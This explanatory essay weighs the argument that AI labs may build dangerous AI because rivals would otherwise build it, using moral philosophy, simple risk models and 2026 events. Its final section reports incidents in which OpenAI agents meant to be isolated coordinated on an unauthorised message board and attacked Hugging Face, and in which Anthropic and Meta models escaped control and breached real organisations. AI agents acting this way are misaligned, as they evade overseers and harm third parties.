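# Building Dangerous AI Because Others Will: The Race Justification and the Duty to Seek Coordination

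## The argument and its premises

Several companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence systems say openly that the technology could lead to catastrophe. Their leaders usually explain their decision to build it by saying that others will build it anyway, with less care. This is the race justification, the claim that building a dangerous technology is permissible because rivals would otherwise build it first, with worse results.

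The argument has some merit, because someone who believes that dangerous AI is coming regardless has a real reason to want careful people in charge of it. But someone who wanted money or fame and needed a respectable reason could easily make the same argument. Its soundness therefore depends much more on whether its premises are true than on whether the speaker is sincere.

On September 23, 2026, the heads of two of these companies briefed the United Nations Security Council. Sam Altman of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, warned, "We could lose control of the future to AI." Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which makes Claude, said that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", according to Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026). Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started its competitor xAI, had told a jury in April that AI "could kill us all", Fortune (2026) reported.

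OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta are frontier labs, meaning companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Most of their serious competitors outside the United States are Chinese, and The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) calls the two countries the dominant players in AI development. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of an essay Amodei published in November 2026, he estimates that the leading American labs are usually a few months apart at most and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six months to a year.

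The labs name roughly the same dangers. Amodei spoke to the Security Council about biological weapons and about losing control of advanced models, as Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) records, and Altman added the concentration of power in a few hands. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains loss of control, the least familiar of these dangers, by comparison with chess. A grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves, but a novice can hardly spot a grandmaster's, and people who supervise a system more competent than themselves are in the novice's position. In the same essay, Anthropic warned that competitive races could lead companies or nations to deploy systems they had no good reason to trust, so the race the labs are in is itself one of the dangers.

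*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two new and more concrete reasons for alarm. One was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. The other was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's software agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack.

### The argument in its makers' words

Before he had a company that built AI, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in a 2015 blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*. On May 25 of that year, he wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and concluded, "I think the answer is almost definitely not." "If it's going to happen anyway", he continued, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested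 a "Manhattan Project for AI" under a nonprofit, so that the technology would belong to the world, and added that the project would obviously comply with and "aggressively support all regulation". Musk replied, "Probably worth a conversation."

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made the exchange public, and Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces it. When Musk's lawyers quoted Altman's line in their *First Amended Complaint* (2024), they left out the word "anyway", making the line somewhat less fatalistic.

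Altman's email barely explains why the new lab would do better than Google. He gave reasons a month later, when he pitched the project again with safety as "a first-class requirement" and a foundation as the owner of the technology. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's (2026) summary of the trial evidence, Altman and Musk agreed in 2015 to build AI more responsibly than the profit-driven companies behind Google and Facebook. In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote to Musk that OpenAI existed partly to avoid an "AGI dictatorship" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine that can do a wide variety of tasks as a human can). Musk feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's lab DeepMind, might create one. Sutskever shared that fear, but he also told Musk that the company structure under negotiation could make Musk the dictator instead.

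Anthropic's founders, some of whom had led the training of OpenAI's GPT-3, gave a different sort of reason. In *Core views* they argued that somebody has to do safety research on frontier models, and that an organisation which puts safety first should be able to train them. The most serious problems may only appear in systems near human level. Some safety techniques only work on large models, and researchers need to see how techniques behave as models get larger. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, the convincing evidence will have to come from large models. Anthropic held that renting access to another company's model wouldn't be enough, because work on a model's inner mechanics and training requires having the model itself. The founders also conceded that research done for the sake of safety might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology.

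The essay never says outright that rivals will build the technology if Anthropic doesn't. It forecasts that AI progress "will probably continue", but that forecast is about the whole field with Anthropic in it, not the field without Anthropic. The essay also says that if safety proved close to unsolvable, the company's efforts might go into "halting AI progress in the meantime", and that the company should act as though safety could be that hard until it has sufficient evidence otherwise.

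Anthropic mentions the rivals explicitly in *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values and behaviour the company intends for its models and which it uses in training them. It describes its own position as "peculiar" and its choice as "a calculated bet". Its reasoning is that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", labs that put safety first should be among the leaders rather than "cede that ground to developers less focused on safety". The passage also appears in the January 2026 edition. For support, Anthropic refers readers to *Core views*, which argues that safety researchers need frontier models but contains very little on whether powerful AI is coming regardless, the condition on which the bet depends. Two paragraphs later in the constitution, Anthropic calls commercial success "central to our mission", since it pays for frontier research and brings influence over policy and industry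 norms. That may well be right, but it also means that Anthropic has a financial interest in the course it argues for, which is a good reason for outsiders to check the argument.

The newest and fullest version of the argument is in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Amodei writes that Anthropic could bring the overall risk from AI below what it would be "if we didn't exist" by building carefully and pressing competitors to copy its safety practices, a strategy he calls a race to the top. He considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that the benefits are great, and he believes that safe AI is possible. If the company ever came to believe otherwise, he writes, "we would stop".

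### Four premises

Put together, these statements amount to an argument with four premises, in which "we" is the lab that offers it:

1. If we abstain, others will build it about as soon.
2. Our taking part makes the outcome better than our abstaining would.
3. One may impose a risk on others in order to lower the total risk they face.
4. No safer alternative, such as an agreement to slow down, is available.

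Therefore building is permissible.

Premise 1 is a counterfactual claim about what would have happened if the lab had not built the AI. Its truth depends on replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the same thing if a given agent did not. The qualifier "about as soon" matters because the effect of abstaining depends on how long the rival would take. Abstaining would change little if a rival would arrive three months later, but if the rival needed ten more years, it would allow ten years of safety research and political preparation, and the lab could no longer call its restraint pointless.

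Premise 2 doesn't follow from premise 1. Even if others would build the technology about as soon, a lab can still make things worse, for instance by frightening them into cutting corners. The comparison has to cover everything the lab's presence changes, including its safety research, its good example and the speed it adds to the field. Amodei grants the last of these when he writes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". The right baseline also depends on which decision is being judged. "If we didn't exist" is the right comparison for the decision to found Anthropic. A lab deciding today whether to train its next model has to ask what would happen if it stopped now, when its staff and customers could go to its competitors, and the answer could be different.

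Premise 3 is the only moral principle on the list, and the statements quoted above include no defense of it. Founders who risk their own savings can naturally call that a "calculated bet", but the labs are also risking the lives of people who never agreed to it. The premise is a form of lesser-evil justification, the claim that a harmful act is permitted because it prevents a much greater harm. The standard example is a fire crew that pulls down one house to save a street. The version the labs need is looser, because it doesn't require the harm prevented to be *much* greater. It would permit a lab to build dangerous AI even if doing so reduced the total risk by only one percentage point.

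Premise 4 states what ethicists call the necessity condition, that no less harmful way of preventing the greater harm is available. For example, a fire crew that could stop a fire with a nearby hydrant may not pull down a house to keep the fire from spreading, however many other houses that would save.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 20% if a lab abstains, 15% if it builds, and 5% if all the leading labs slow down together. If the lab can only abstain or build, building cuts the risk by a quarter, and a lab that accepts premise 3 may go ahead. If a joint slowdown is also possible, building is still less risky than abstaining, but the relevant comparison is now with the slowdown, and building carries three times as much risk as that.

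Even if all four premises are true, they show only that the lab may build dangerous AI, not that it must or that it may build as fast as it can.

### Three claims that people run together

Defenders of the labs often shift between "it makes no difference", "we are safer" and "our country must win". Each claim needs its own evidence, and the claims sometimes conflict.

The strongest form of premise 1 is the claim that a lab's decision to build dangerous AI makes no difference. If the harm would have happened anyway, the excuse goes, nobody can blame the lab for it. But a lab that makes no difference can't also claim to improve matters. Amodei avoids this contradiction by separating whether AI gets built from how it gets built. He argues that when many actors can build powerful AI, the size of the risk depends on the safeguards, testing and restraint of whoever builds it. This position is coherent,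 but it depends entirely on premise 2.

Premise 2 is usually shortened to "We are safer", and to support it a lab has to compare its own conduct and influence with those of its rivals. Any lab can make the claim. OpenAI's founders made it against Google, and Anthropic makes it against unnamed developers "less focused on safety". Altman gave the Security Council a good reason to be suspicious of such claims, including his own and those of the other founders discussed here. The New Republic's *Tech Bosses Warn U.N. AI Is “Risk to Humanity as a Whole”* quotes him as saying that a company or country that thinks only it can be trusted with AI "can use that belief to justify almost anything else".

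"Our country must win" shifts the argument from a lab to a nation. President Donald Trump told the General Assembly that same week, "We're leading now over China by a lot", and "we're going to keep it that way", The Korea Times reported. Any American lab can use this claim to justify its work, however careless it is. The claim also gives weak support to any single lab, because if Anthropic closed tomorrow, OpenAI and Google would still be American companies. Amodei's claim that authoritarian states must not build AI first supports a democratic lead, but it supports Anthropic's part in that lead only if the lead would shrink without Anthropic.

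### Why the fourth premise can change

The possible alternatives vary in strictness. A pause means halting the training of more capable models for a time. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities grow. Amodei, who has called for pacing since September 2026, says it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Others want a permanent ban. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, for example, have a bill against AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A lab that proved a ban was unachievable would still not have established premise 4, because a slower pace might be achievable.

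The premise can also be true at one date and false at another. Amodei thinks the 2023 proposals for a pause "made little sense" because the models of the day were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, or giving a system the goals its makers intend, in dangerous models. By 2026 he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He objected to the 2023 proposals because an agreement would have done little for safety, which is a separate question from whether one was achievable. A critic could reply that governments might have used those years to build the institutions an agreement needs.

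In November 2026 he called a pause *infeasible* and *undesirable*, and these two claims also need to be considered separately. If a pause is infeasible, that supports premise 4. If it is undesirable even with every rival on board, the argument rests on AI's benefits and no longer depends on a race.

Politics can also affect whether premise 4 holds. Hürriyet Daily News reported that in September 2026 the United States opposed a global regulatory body for AI at the Security Council, while China's ambassador called for stronger regulatory frameworks. Yet that same week, Washington and Beijing were discussing a system for notifying each other of serious AI incidents. In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech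 Policy Roundup*, think it is unclear how lawmakers will interpret that. None of this is an agreement to slow down, but a lab that concluded premise 4 was true in 2015 or 2023 can't assume it still holds for its next training run.

Labs that rely on premise 4 also influence whether it is true. A lab that fights safety laws, or tells every government that slowing down is impossible, makes an agreement less likely and can then accurately say that none exists. Altman promised in 2015 to support all regulation aggressively. Musk's *First Amended Complaint* accuses OpenAI of using charitable assets to defeat SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of frontier models. Musk is a competitor as well as a plaintiff, so this is only an allegation. If it were true, OpenAI could hardly cite the lack of such a law as its reason for racing.

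A lab can instead make coordination more likely. One way is a conditional commitment, a promise to slow down or stop if stated conditions are met, usually that rivals do the same. A lab can also help with verification, which means checking that the parties to an agreement are keeping it, for example by letting outside evaluators work inside the company. No lab can produce an agreement alone, and Amodei points out that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support. A lab can still appeal to premise 4 if it has tried to coordinate and failed, but if it has never tried, it doesn't know whether the premise is true.

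## "Someone else will build it anyway"

Premise 1 of the race justification is that if a lab doesn't build dangerous AI, others will build it about as soon. Chemists and arms dealers used this excuse long before AI companies did, and philosophers have argued about it for fifty years.

### George's job

The best-known case comes from Bernard Williams, a British philosopher and critic of utilitarianism, the view that the right act is whichever one produces the most happiness overall. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), Williams describes George, who has just finished a PhD in chemistry. George is in poor health, he has small children, and his wife's job is straining the family. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George refuses because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that refusing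 won't make the job or the laboratory go away, and that the post will go instead to a man with no scruples, who will probably push the research along with greater zeal. The older chemist made the offer partly because that man's zeal alarms him.

Williams rejected the utilitarian answer that George should obviously take the job because his family gains and the weapons come more slowly. He argued that utilitarians hold people as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, a doctrine he called negative responsibility. This makes George responsible for the other man's research. But George may have built his life around commitments such as his opposition to these weapons. If he has to drop them whenever someone else's plans change which choice has the best outcome, his actions no longer come from his own convictions, and Williams considered that an attack on his integrity.

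Williams thought other considerations could sometimes outweigh integrity. In his companion case, a traveller named Jim comes upon soldiers who are about to shoot twenty captives. Their captain offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots one. Williams supposed that Jim should probably do it. Even so, if Jim refuses, the soldiers are the ones who kill the captives. A captain who told him "you leave me with no alternative" would be lying, "like most who use that phrase". Similarly, a lab that stopped building dangerous AI would not be forcing its rivals to build it.

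A lab that says abstaining would lead to many more deaths is claiming to be in Jim's position. But Jim knows what will happen if he refuses, while the lab has only its own forecast of what its rivals will do. The captives are also begging Jim to accept, and nobody has begged the lab to go ahead. George's case doesn't fit well either. He is useful in the weapons laboratory because he lacks zeal, whereas a lab that wants to stay at the frontier has to work about as hard as the zealous candidate who would take the job if George refused.

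Williams admitted that examples like these leave out other courses of action and ignore how the agent got into the situation. Both omissions matter here. The people who run AI labs often founded them, whereas George didn't found the weapons laboratory. Williams also dismissed the idea that George's choice might set a precedent, since George had no public role, but the head of a frontier lab has a very public one.

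### Harm in small shares

Jonathan Glover, another British philosopher, took the excuse more seriously. In "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", Glover (1975) remarked that most people tend not to take "if I don't do it, someone else will" very seriously, but that anyone who judges acts by their consequences will find it very hard to dispute. He accepted that an act which truly makes no difference isn't wrong. But he thought people often mistakenly believe they make no difference, as explained in Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a summary for an ethics course.

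Glover's most famous example involves a hundred villagers, each with a lunch of a hundred beans, and a hundred bandits. In the first raid, each bandit steals one plateful. In the second, each takes a single bean from every plate, and the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm" (quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting*, 2013). The villagers are as hungry as they were after the first raid. Glover concluded that when harm builds up in amounts too small to notice, each person is responsible for a share of the total, so each bandit is still responsible for one lunch. By the same reasoning, a lab whose new model speeds up the whole field by a week is responsible for that week, however small it seems.

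But suppose another bandit is waiting outside the village to replace anyone who stays at home. The villagers now lose every bean whatever any one bandit decides, so dividing up the harm no longer shows that a bandit who stayed at home would help them. Premise 1 describes this situation.

Derek Parfit addressed this argument in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. Parfit held that an act can be wrong, even if it harms nobody by itself, because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. He limited the people who harm someone together to the smallest group who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. Suppose a poisoner has given a man a drug that will kill him painfully within minutes, and a bystander can save someone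 else's life only by doing something that kills the poisoned man at once. Parfit did not count the bystander as one of those who harmed the man, because the smallest such group is the poisoner alone.

The leading labs look more like the two shooters, though those that rely on premise 1 see themselves as the bystander. In the bystander's case, the poison is already in the man's body, but the labs' rivals haven't built their next models yet and are using the same excuse to build them. The bystander comparison would fit only if somebody outside the group would build the technology about as soon without any of the leading labs.

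### Arms sales and careers

Arms sellers are probably the best-known users of this excuse. In September 2014, the Hong Kong police fired tear gas at pro-democracy protesters, and it emerged that a British company had supplied the gas with its government's approval. Philip Hammond, the Foreign Secretary, answered that Hong Kong could have bought it from the United States.

The legal philosopher John Gardner argued that accomplices make a difference to the world through the principal, the person who commits the wrong. An arms seller therefore has to ask how the sale changes what the buyer does. AI labs are mostly principals, since they train the models themselves. Their investors and chip suppliers are more like the arms seller.

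Elementary economics gives a rough idea of how much one seller's withdrawal reduces sales. The price rises a little, so the other sellers offer more and buyers purchase less. Suppose that when the price rises by 1%, the other sellers supply *S*% more and buyers purchase *D*% less. The share of the withdrawn goods that is not replaced is then about *D*/(*S* + *D*), or half if *S* and *D* are equal. For the seller's excuse to hold, all of the goods must be replaced, which happens only at the extremes, when rivals can supply any quantity at the old price or buyers will pay whatever it takes.

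William MacAskill, a philosopher and a founder of the effective altruism movement, applied similar reasoning to jobs in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014). He argued that the good you do in a job is only what you achieve beyond what your replacement would have. If you turn down a job at a charity, the charity will often hire someone nearly as good. You may do more good by taking a highly paid job in finance and giving most of the money away, because whoever would otherwise have had the job would probably have given much less. The same reasoning reduces the harm attributable to anyone who takes a morally dubious job.

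MacAskill and Benjamin Todd accept this reasoning, but they later wrote for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that in the vast majority of cases it is a mistake to take a seriously harmful job for the sake of a greater good.

### What four months are worth

"Someone else will build it" can mean that rivals would build the same systems on the same date (full replacement), fewer or less dangerous systems (partial replacement), or the same systems later (delay). Quantity matters most for tear gas, but the date may matter more for a technology that could cause a global catastrophe the first time it goes wrong.

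Suppose three labs are close to building such a technology. One drops out, and the technology arrives four months later than it would have. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe without the delay is 20%, and that each extra year of safety research and political preparation lowers it by three percentage points. The four-month delay then lowers it by one point. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, the delay saves 80 million lives in expectation.

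Even if everybody wasted the four months, the delay would have some value. A catastrophe with a one in five chance of happening would come four months later, for an expected gain of about 530 million years of life (8 billion people × 0.2 × ⅓ of a year). But if the technology would have gone well, its benefits would also come four months later, and people would die waiting for medicines.

The excuse still applies to most of the risk, because 19 of the 20 points would be there without the departing lab. But if the lab stays, it can't say that it makes no difference. It adds one point by arriving sooner, so it needs premise 2, that its taking part improves the outcome, to show that it removes more than one point in some other way.

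The four-month figure also depends on the other two labs continuing. Suppose that after the first lab quit, a second exit would add 20 months of delay, and a third would add another eight years because everyone else is far behind. Together, the three labs are bringing the technology forward by ten years. Yet each can truthfully say that, if the other two continue, its own work brings the technology forward by only four months. Those three claims add up to one year, which leaves nine years that no lab has accounted for.

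The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, divides the ten years differently. It averages what each party adds over every order in which the parties could join or leave, which here assigns each lab 40 months. A lab leaving alone would still give the world four more months. But a lab that cites those four months to show that restraint is pointless is counting only what it can achieve alone.

### If one company left

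New labs founded as safer alternatives have so far added to the number of competitors. OpenAI didn't displace Google, Anthropic didn't displace OpenAI, and all three now compete at the frontier alongside Musk's xAI. George would keep the zealot out by taking the only post in his laboratory, but starting a careful AI company doesn't keep anyone out. This history doesn't prove that the newcomers sped up development, since Google might have moved just as fast without OpenAI, but it offers no evidence that they took a careless rival's place.

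Whether someone can undo the effect of entering the field by leaving it depends partly on how few people the field relies on. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the dangers of AI, Amodei (2026) writes that he and his co-founders were among the first to document scaling laws, the finding that AI systems improve predictably with more computing power and training. Those laws gave companies a reason to spend enormous sums on larger models. Alec Radford led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model in 2018. If he had retired that year, someone else might have had the same idea a month later, or the field might have spent years on something else, and we can't know which.

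A later case suggests that showing an idea works can matter more than having it. Before OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024, researchers in many places were already using trial and error to train models to reason at length before answering. After the release, companies invested heavily in the method. One participant in an online debate about Anthropic cited this when guessing that advanced AI would be delayed by five to ten years if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all stopped.

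That guess looks high, given how closely Chinese models trail American ones, but the current gap understates how long the followers would take alone. Followers learn from each release what is possible, and often how to do it, so without the leaders a six-month gap might turn out to be two or three years of work. If only one leader left, the followers could still copy the others, so the concentration of talent is much better evidence that a joint exit would matter than that a single exit would.

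Much of what a departing lab leaves behind would also go to its competitors. Factories can't quickly change their output of advanced chips, so rivals would probably take over most of the lab's computing capacity. Many of its customers and engineers would move to them too. Investors might fund another lab, though some might wonder why a leading company had abandoned such a profitable business. On these grounds, one exit would probably delay dangerous AI by weeks or months, not years.

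The political effects are harder to estimate. People who think one exit would change a great deal point out that companies rarely give up a business worth billions because its product might kill everyone. If a frontier lab did so, its warnings would be much harder to dismiss as marketing, and employees of other labs would have to explain to their families why they were staying. Glover wrote, in a passage that Stafforini reproduces, that acts of moral independence have a wider effect, helping to create "a climate where social pressures are less".

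No frontier lab has left the race, so we can only guess how much effect leaving would have. People would have to take a lab's reasons seriously if it left while it was winning, but they would reasonably assume that money was the reason if it was running out of it. The labs also argue that they would lose their influence over rivals and governments by leaving, and that has to count against whatever leaving achieved.

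### Is it inevitable?

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on January 26, 2026, Amodei calls the idea of stopping AI, or even substantially slowing it, "fundamentally untenable". He writes that the formula for building powerful AI is so simple that the creation of such AI was probably inevitable once humanity had invented the transistor. He then states premise 1 almost word for word: "If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast." He adds that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going.

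The transistor point does little to support Amodei's argument, because a technology that is inevitable in the long run could still arrive in 2028 or 2048. "Nearly as fast" does address the timing, but he doesn't estimate how fast. He also allows for some slowing, arguing that if democracies deny autocracies advanced chips, they can gain a lead of a few years and use part of it to build more carefully. By September he was publicly calling for the industry to pace itself.

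Early in the essay, Amodei calls the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". Some readers asked why he didn't have the same worry about his own claim that slowing down is untenable. A lab that expects its rivals to continue will continue, and the rivals will take that as proof that they were right to expect it. Legislators who hear the same prediction from every lab will see little point in a law, and its absence will then seem to confirm the prediction. Everyone involved can be sincere, but someone who runs one of a handful of leading labs partly decides what those labs will do when he predicts it.

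In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Amodei had essentially affirmed his commitment to racing. He was struck that Amodei didn't even discuss building the capacity to slow down later if necessary. His charitable explanation was that Amodei felt he couldn't be seen talking about it. Mowshowitz also quotes Harlan Stewart, who accused Amodei of reversing the burden of proof. In *Core views*, Anthropic had wanted evidence before ruling out the worst, whereas in Amodei's new essay, much more significant action has to wait for stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger. Stewart has a point, though the earlier statement was about the company's own assumptions and the later one is mainly about what governments should force on everybody.

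Quartz took the essay to imply that nobody inside the race can be trusted to slow it down, because the prize is too valuable. On that reading, the claim that someone else will build dangerous AI anyway is an argument for outside restraint, and companies that believe it should be asking governments to restrain them.

Amodei could still be right. A self-fulfilling belief is true once enough people act on it, and one lab that stopped believing it would change little unless others did too. The labs might also have reasons to race whatever they believed about inevitability. But what happened over "the last few years", which Amodei cites, is weak evidence of what the leading labs could achieve if they wanted to slow down. The best-known attempt at a slowdown in those years was a March 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause, which Musk signed but Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not.

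## The claim to be the safer builder

Premise 2 is that a lab improves the outcome by taking part. Labs usually defend this premise by saying they are more careful than their competitors. They can't all be the most careful, but several could each be more careful than whoever would win without them.

### How a careful lab could help

A careful lab might reach a dangerous capability first and handle it better. It could keep the model private, study it, and warn the people it threatens before anyone else has the same capability. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the policy analyst Samuel Hammond mentions the narrow window that cyber defenders have before freely downloadable models match Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. If a careless lab had developed such a model first and published it immediately, defenders would have had no window.

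A lab at the frontier can also do safety research on the strongest models, as Anthropic argued in *Core views*. But this research makes other companies' models safer only if the lab publishes it and those companies use it.

Governments also need someone to tell them how AI is developing. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish points out that most AI research happens inside the frontier labs, so policymakers have trouble finding out how fast it is moving. A company that has left the frontier won't know much about next year's models, so it can't tell governments much about them.

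Amodei relies most on the race to the top, his strategy of pressing rivals to copy Anthropic's safety practices. His November essay explains how recruits help. Many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. When they accept, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always "become much more interested in X". He has sometimes seen customers and the media have the same effect.

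This is plausible, because good researchers are scarce and the labs compete hard for them. But Amodei doesn't name any X in the passage, so nobody can check whether rivals adopted it or only took an interest. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic will praise X regardless of their views, misleading rivals about how much candidates care about it.

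Amodei's claim about the race to the top is that a lab can have influence without winning, though it has more if it leads. He denies that the phrase means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence in order to race to the top, and that it draws its rivals into both races. He considers this a bad tradeoff because, in his view, Anthropic's own standards are far too low and a lab in second place could still set an example.

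### When taking part lowers the risk

A simple model shows how these effects combine. Let *R* be the chance of catastrophe if the lab abstains. If it takes part, it has a probability *q* of reaching dangerous capabilities first, in which case the chance of catastrophe is *S*, the lab's own risk. Otherwise a rival gets there first, and the chance is *R* + *a*. Here *a* is the risk the lab adds to its rivals by making the race faster, minus whatever risk it removes by influencing them well. The total risk if the lab takes part is then

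*q* × *S* + (1 − *q*) × (*R* + *a*).

Suppose *R* is 20%, *S* is 10% and *q* is 0.3, so the lab is twice as safe as its rivals and has a 30% chance of beating them. If *a* is five percentage points, the total risk is 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 25% = 20.5%. This is higher than *R*, so the lab should stay out. If *a* is three points, the total falls to 19.1% and the lab should take part.

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at around 40%, but says his figure is very rough and changes from day to day.

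The lab is equally careful in both calculations, so the difference in results comes from *a*. In general, taking part lowers the risk only if *a* is less than *q*/(1 − *q*) × (*R* − *S*), which is about 4.3 points here. The lab's care helps only in the 30% of cases where it wins, while its effect on its rivals matters in the other 70%. If the lab were only somewhat safer than its rivals, with *S* at 15%, the limit on *a* would fall to about 2.1 points.

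A lab could respond by trying harder to win. If *q* rose to 0.5 and *S* stayed at 10%, the lab could add as much as ten points. But a lab usually improves its chances by going faster, which pushes its rivals to go faster too and leaves the lab less time to be careful. So *a* and *S* would probably rise along with *q*.

In a race to the top, *a* is negative if the lab's influence on its rivals is good enough. If the lab took two points off its rivals' risk, it would be worth having even if it never won and was no safer than they are.

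The model takes *R* as fixed, though the lab's exit might delay the whole field and so lower *R*. It also ignores what happens after the first lab finishes. If a careless rival finishes six months later, a careful winner has achieved little unless it uses those months to protect people from the rival's systems. Amodei expects well-built AI to be among the best defenses against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. If the lab is relying on that defense, *S* has to include the chance that it fails.

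### How much speed a lab adds

Nobody can observe the race without Anthropic in it, so *a* can't be measured directly. The best evidence on one lab's speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that tests frontier models. From mid-August to late October, its staff studied Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and held about fifteen interviews with key employees.

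METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate was highly uncertain, and METR wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. According to the findings quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's scores on an index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

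The figure depends on the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different methods of analysis, and only 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speedup. It guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the speedup, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In informal polls, Anthropic employees said the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence.

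METR measured how fast Anthropic was moving, not how much Anthropic speeds up everyone else. Its rivals also use AI to do research and might have sped up just as much on their own. Still, the finding makes premise 2 harder to defend. Rivals who want to keep up with a leader moving twice as fast have to hurry. And unless Anthropic's safety research has also doubled in speed, it gets less done between one level of capability and the next, so Anthropic's own risk has probably risen too.

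On September 12, about a month after METR started work, Amodei called on the industry to slow down. He could do so without hypocrisy, because someone who can see the acceleration from inside an AI company has a good reason to want everyone to slow down together. He may also think that Anthropic would lose its influence if it slowed down alone.

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about a hundred pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but defended the redactions by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. If he is right, the secrecy keeps *a* down, but Anthropic has also discovered things that would speed up its rivals if they leaked, and engineers who change jobs take a lot of what they know with them.

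### What rivals copied

The labs' promises to pause look at first like a success for the race to the top. In 2023, Anthropic committed to pause scaling its models, or delay releasing them, if its safety procedures couldn't keep up. By 2025, Meta and OpenAI had made similar promises. Senator Sanders reminded all three companies of these commitments in a letter that Mowshowitz reproduces.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven outside experts graded nine companies. Some of these pledges now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The experts thought this had undermined safety frameworks "across the board".

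They also found that five American labs published or updated fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached. That is good news, but the laws may have done more to prompt it than Anthropic's example did.

Outside testing is better evidence for Amodei. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models for its first report on the risk that AI agents might intentionally cause harm inside an AI company. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control over the report, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. In September 2026, OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising to let outside evaluators work inside the company.

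But labs can also copy each other's concessions. The Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually abandoned their bans on military uses of their models between 2024 and 2026. People disagree about whether AI companies should work for the military, but a company that drops a restriction makes it harder for its competitors to keep theirs.

Rivals seem to copy some safety practices, especially those that don't make them lose their place in the race. A promise to pause could make them lose it. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it doesn't.

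### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them had joined the attack. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI had been training models with access to such a board for months and noticed only after the attack.

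Anthropic and Meta then reviewed their own records and reported that their models had also escaped their control, according to Sanders's letter. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April.

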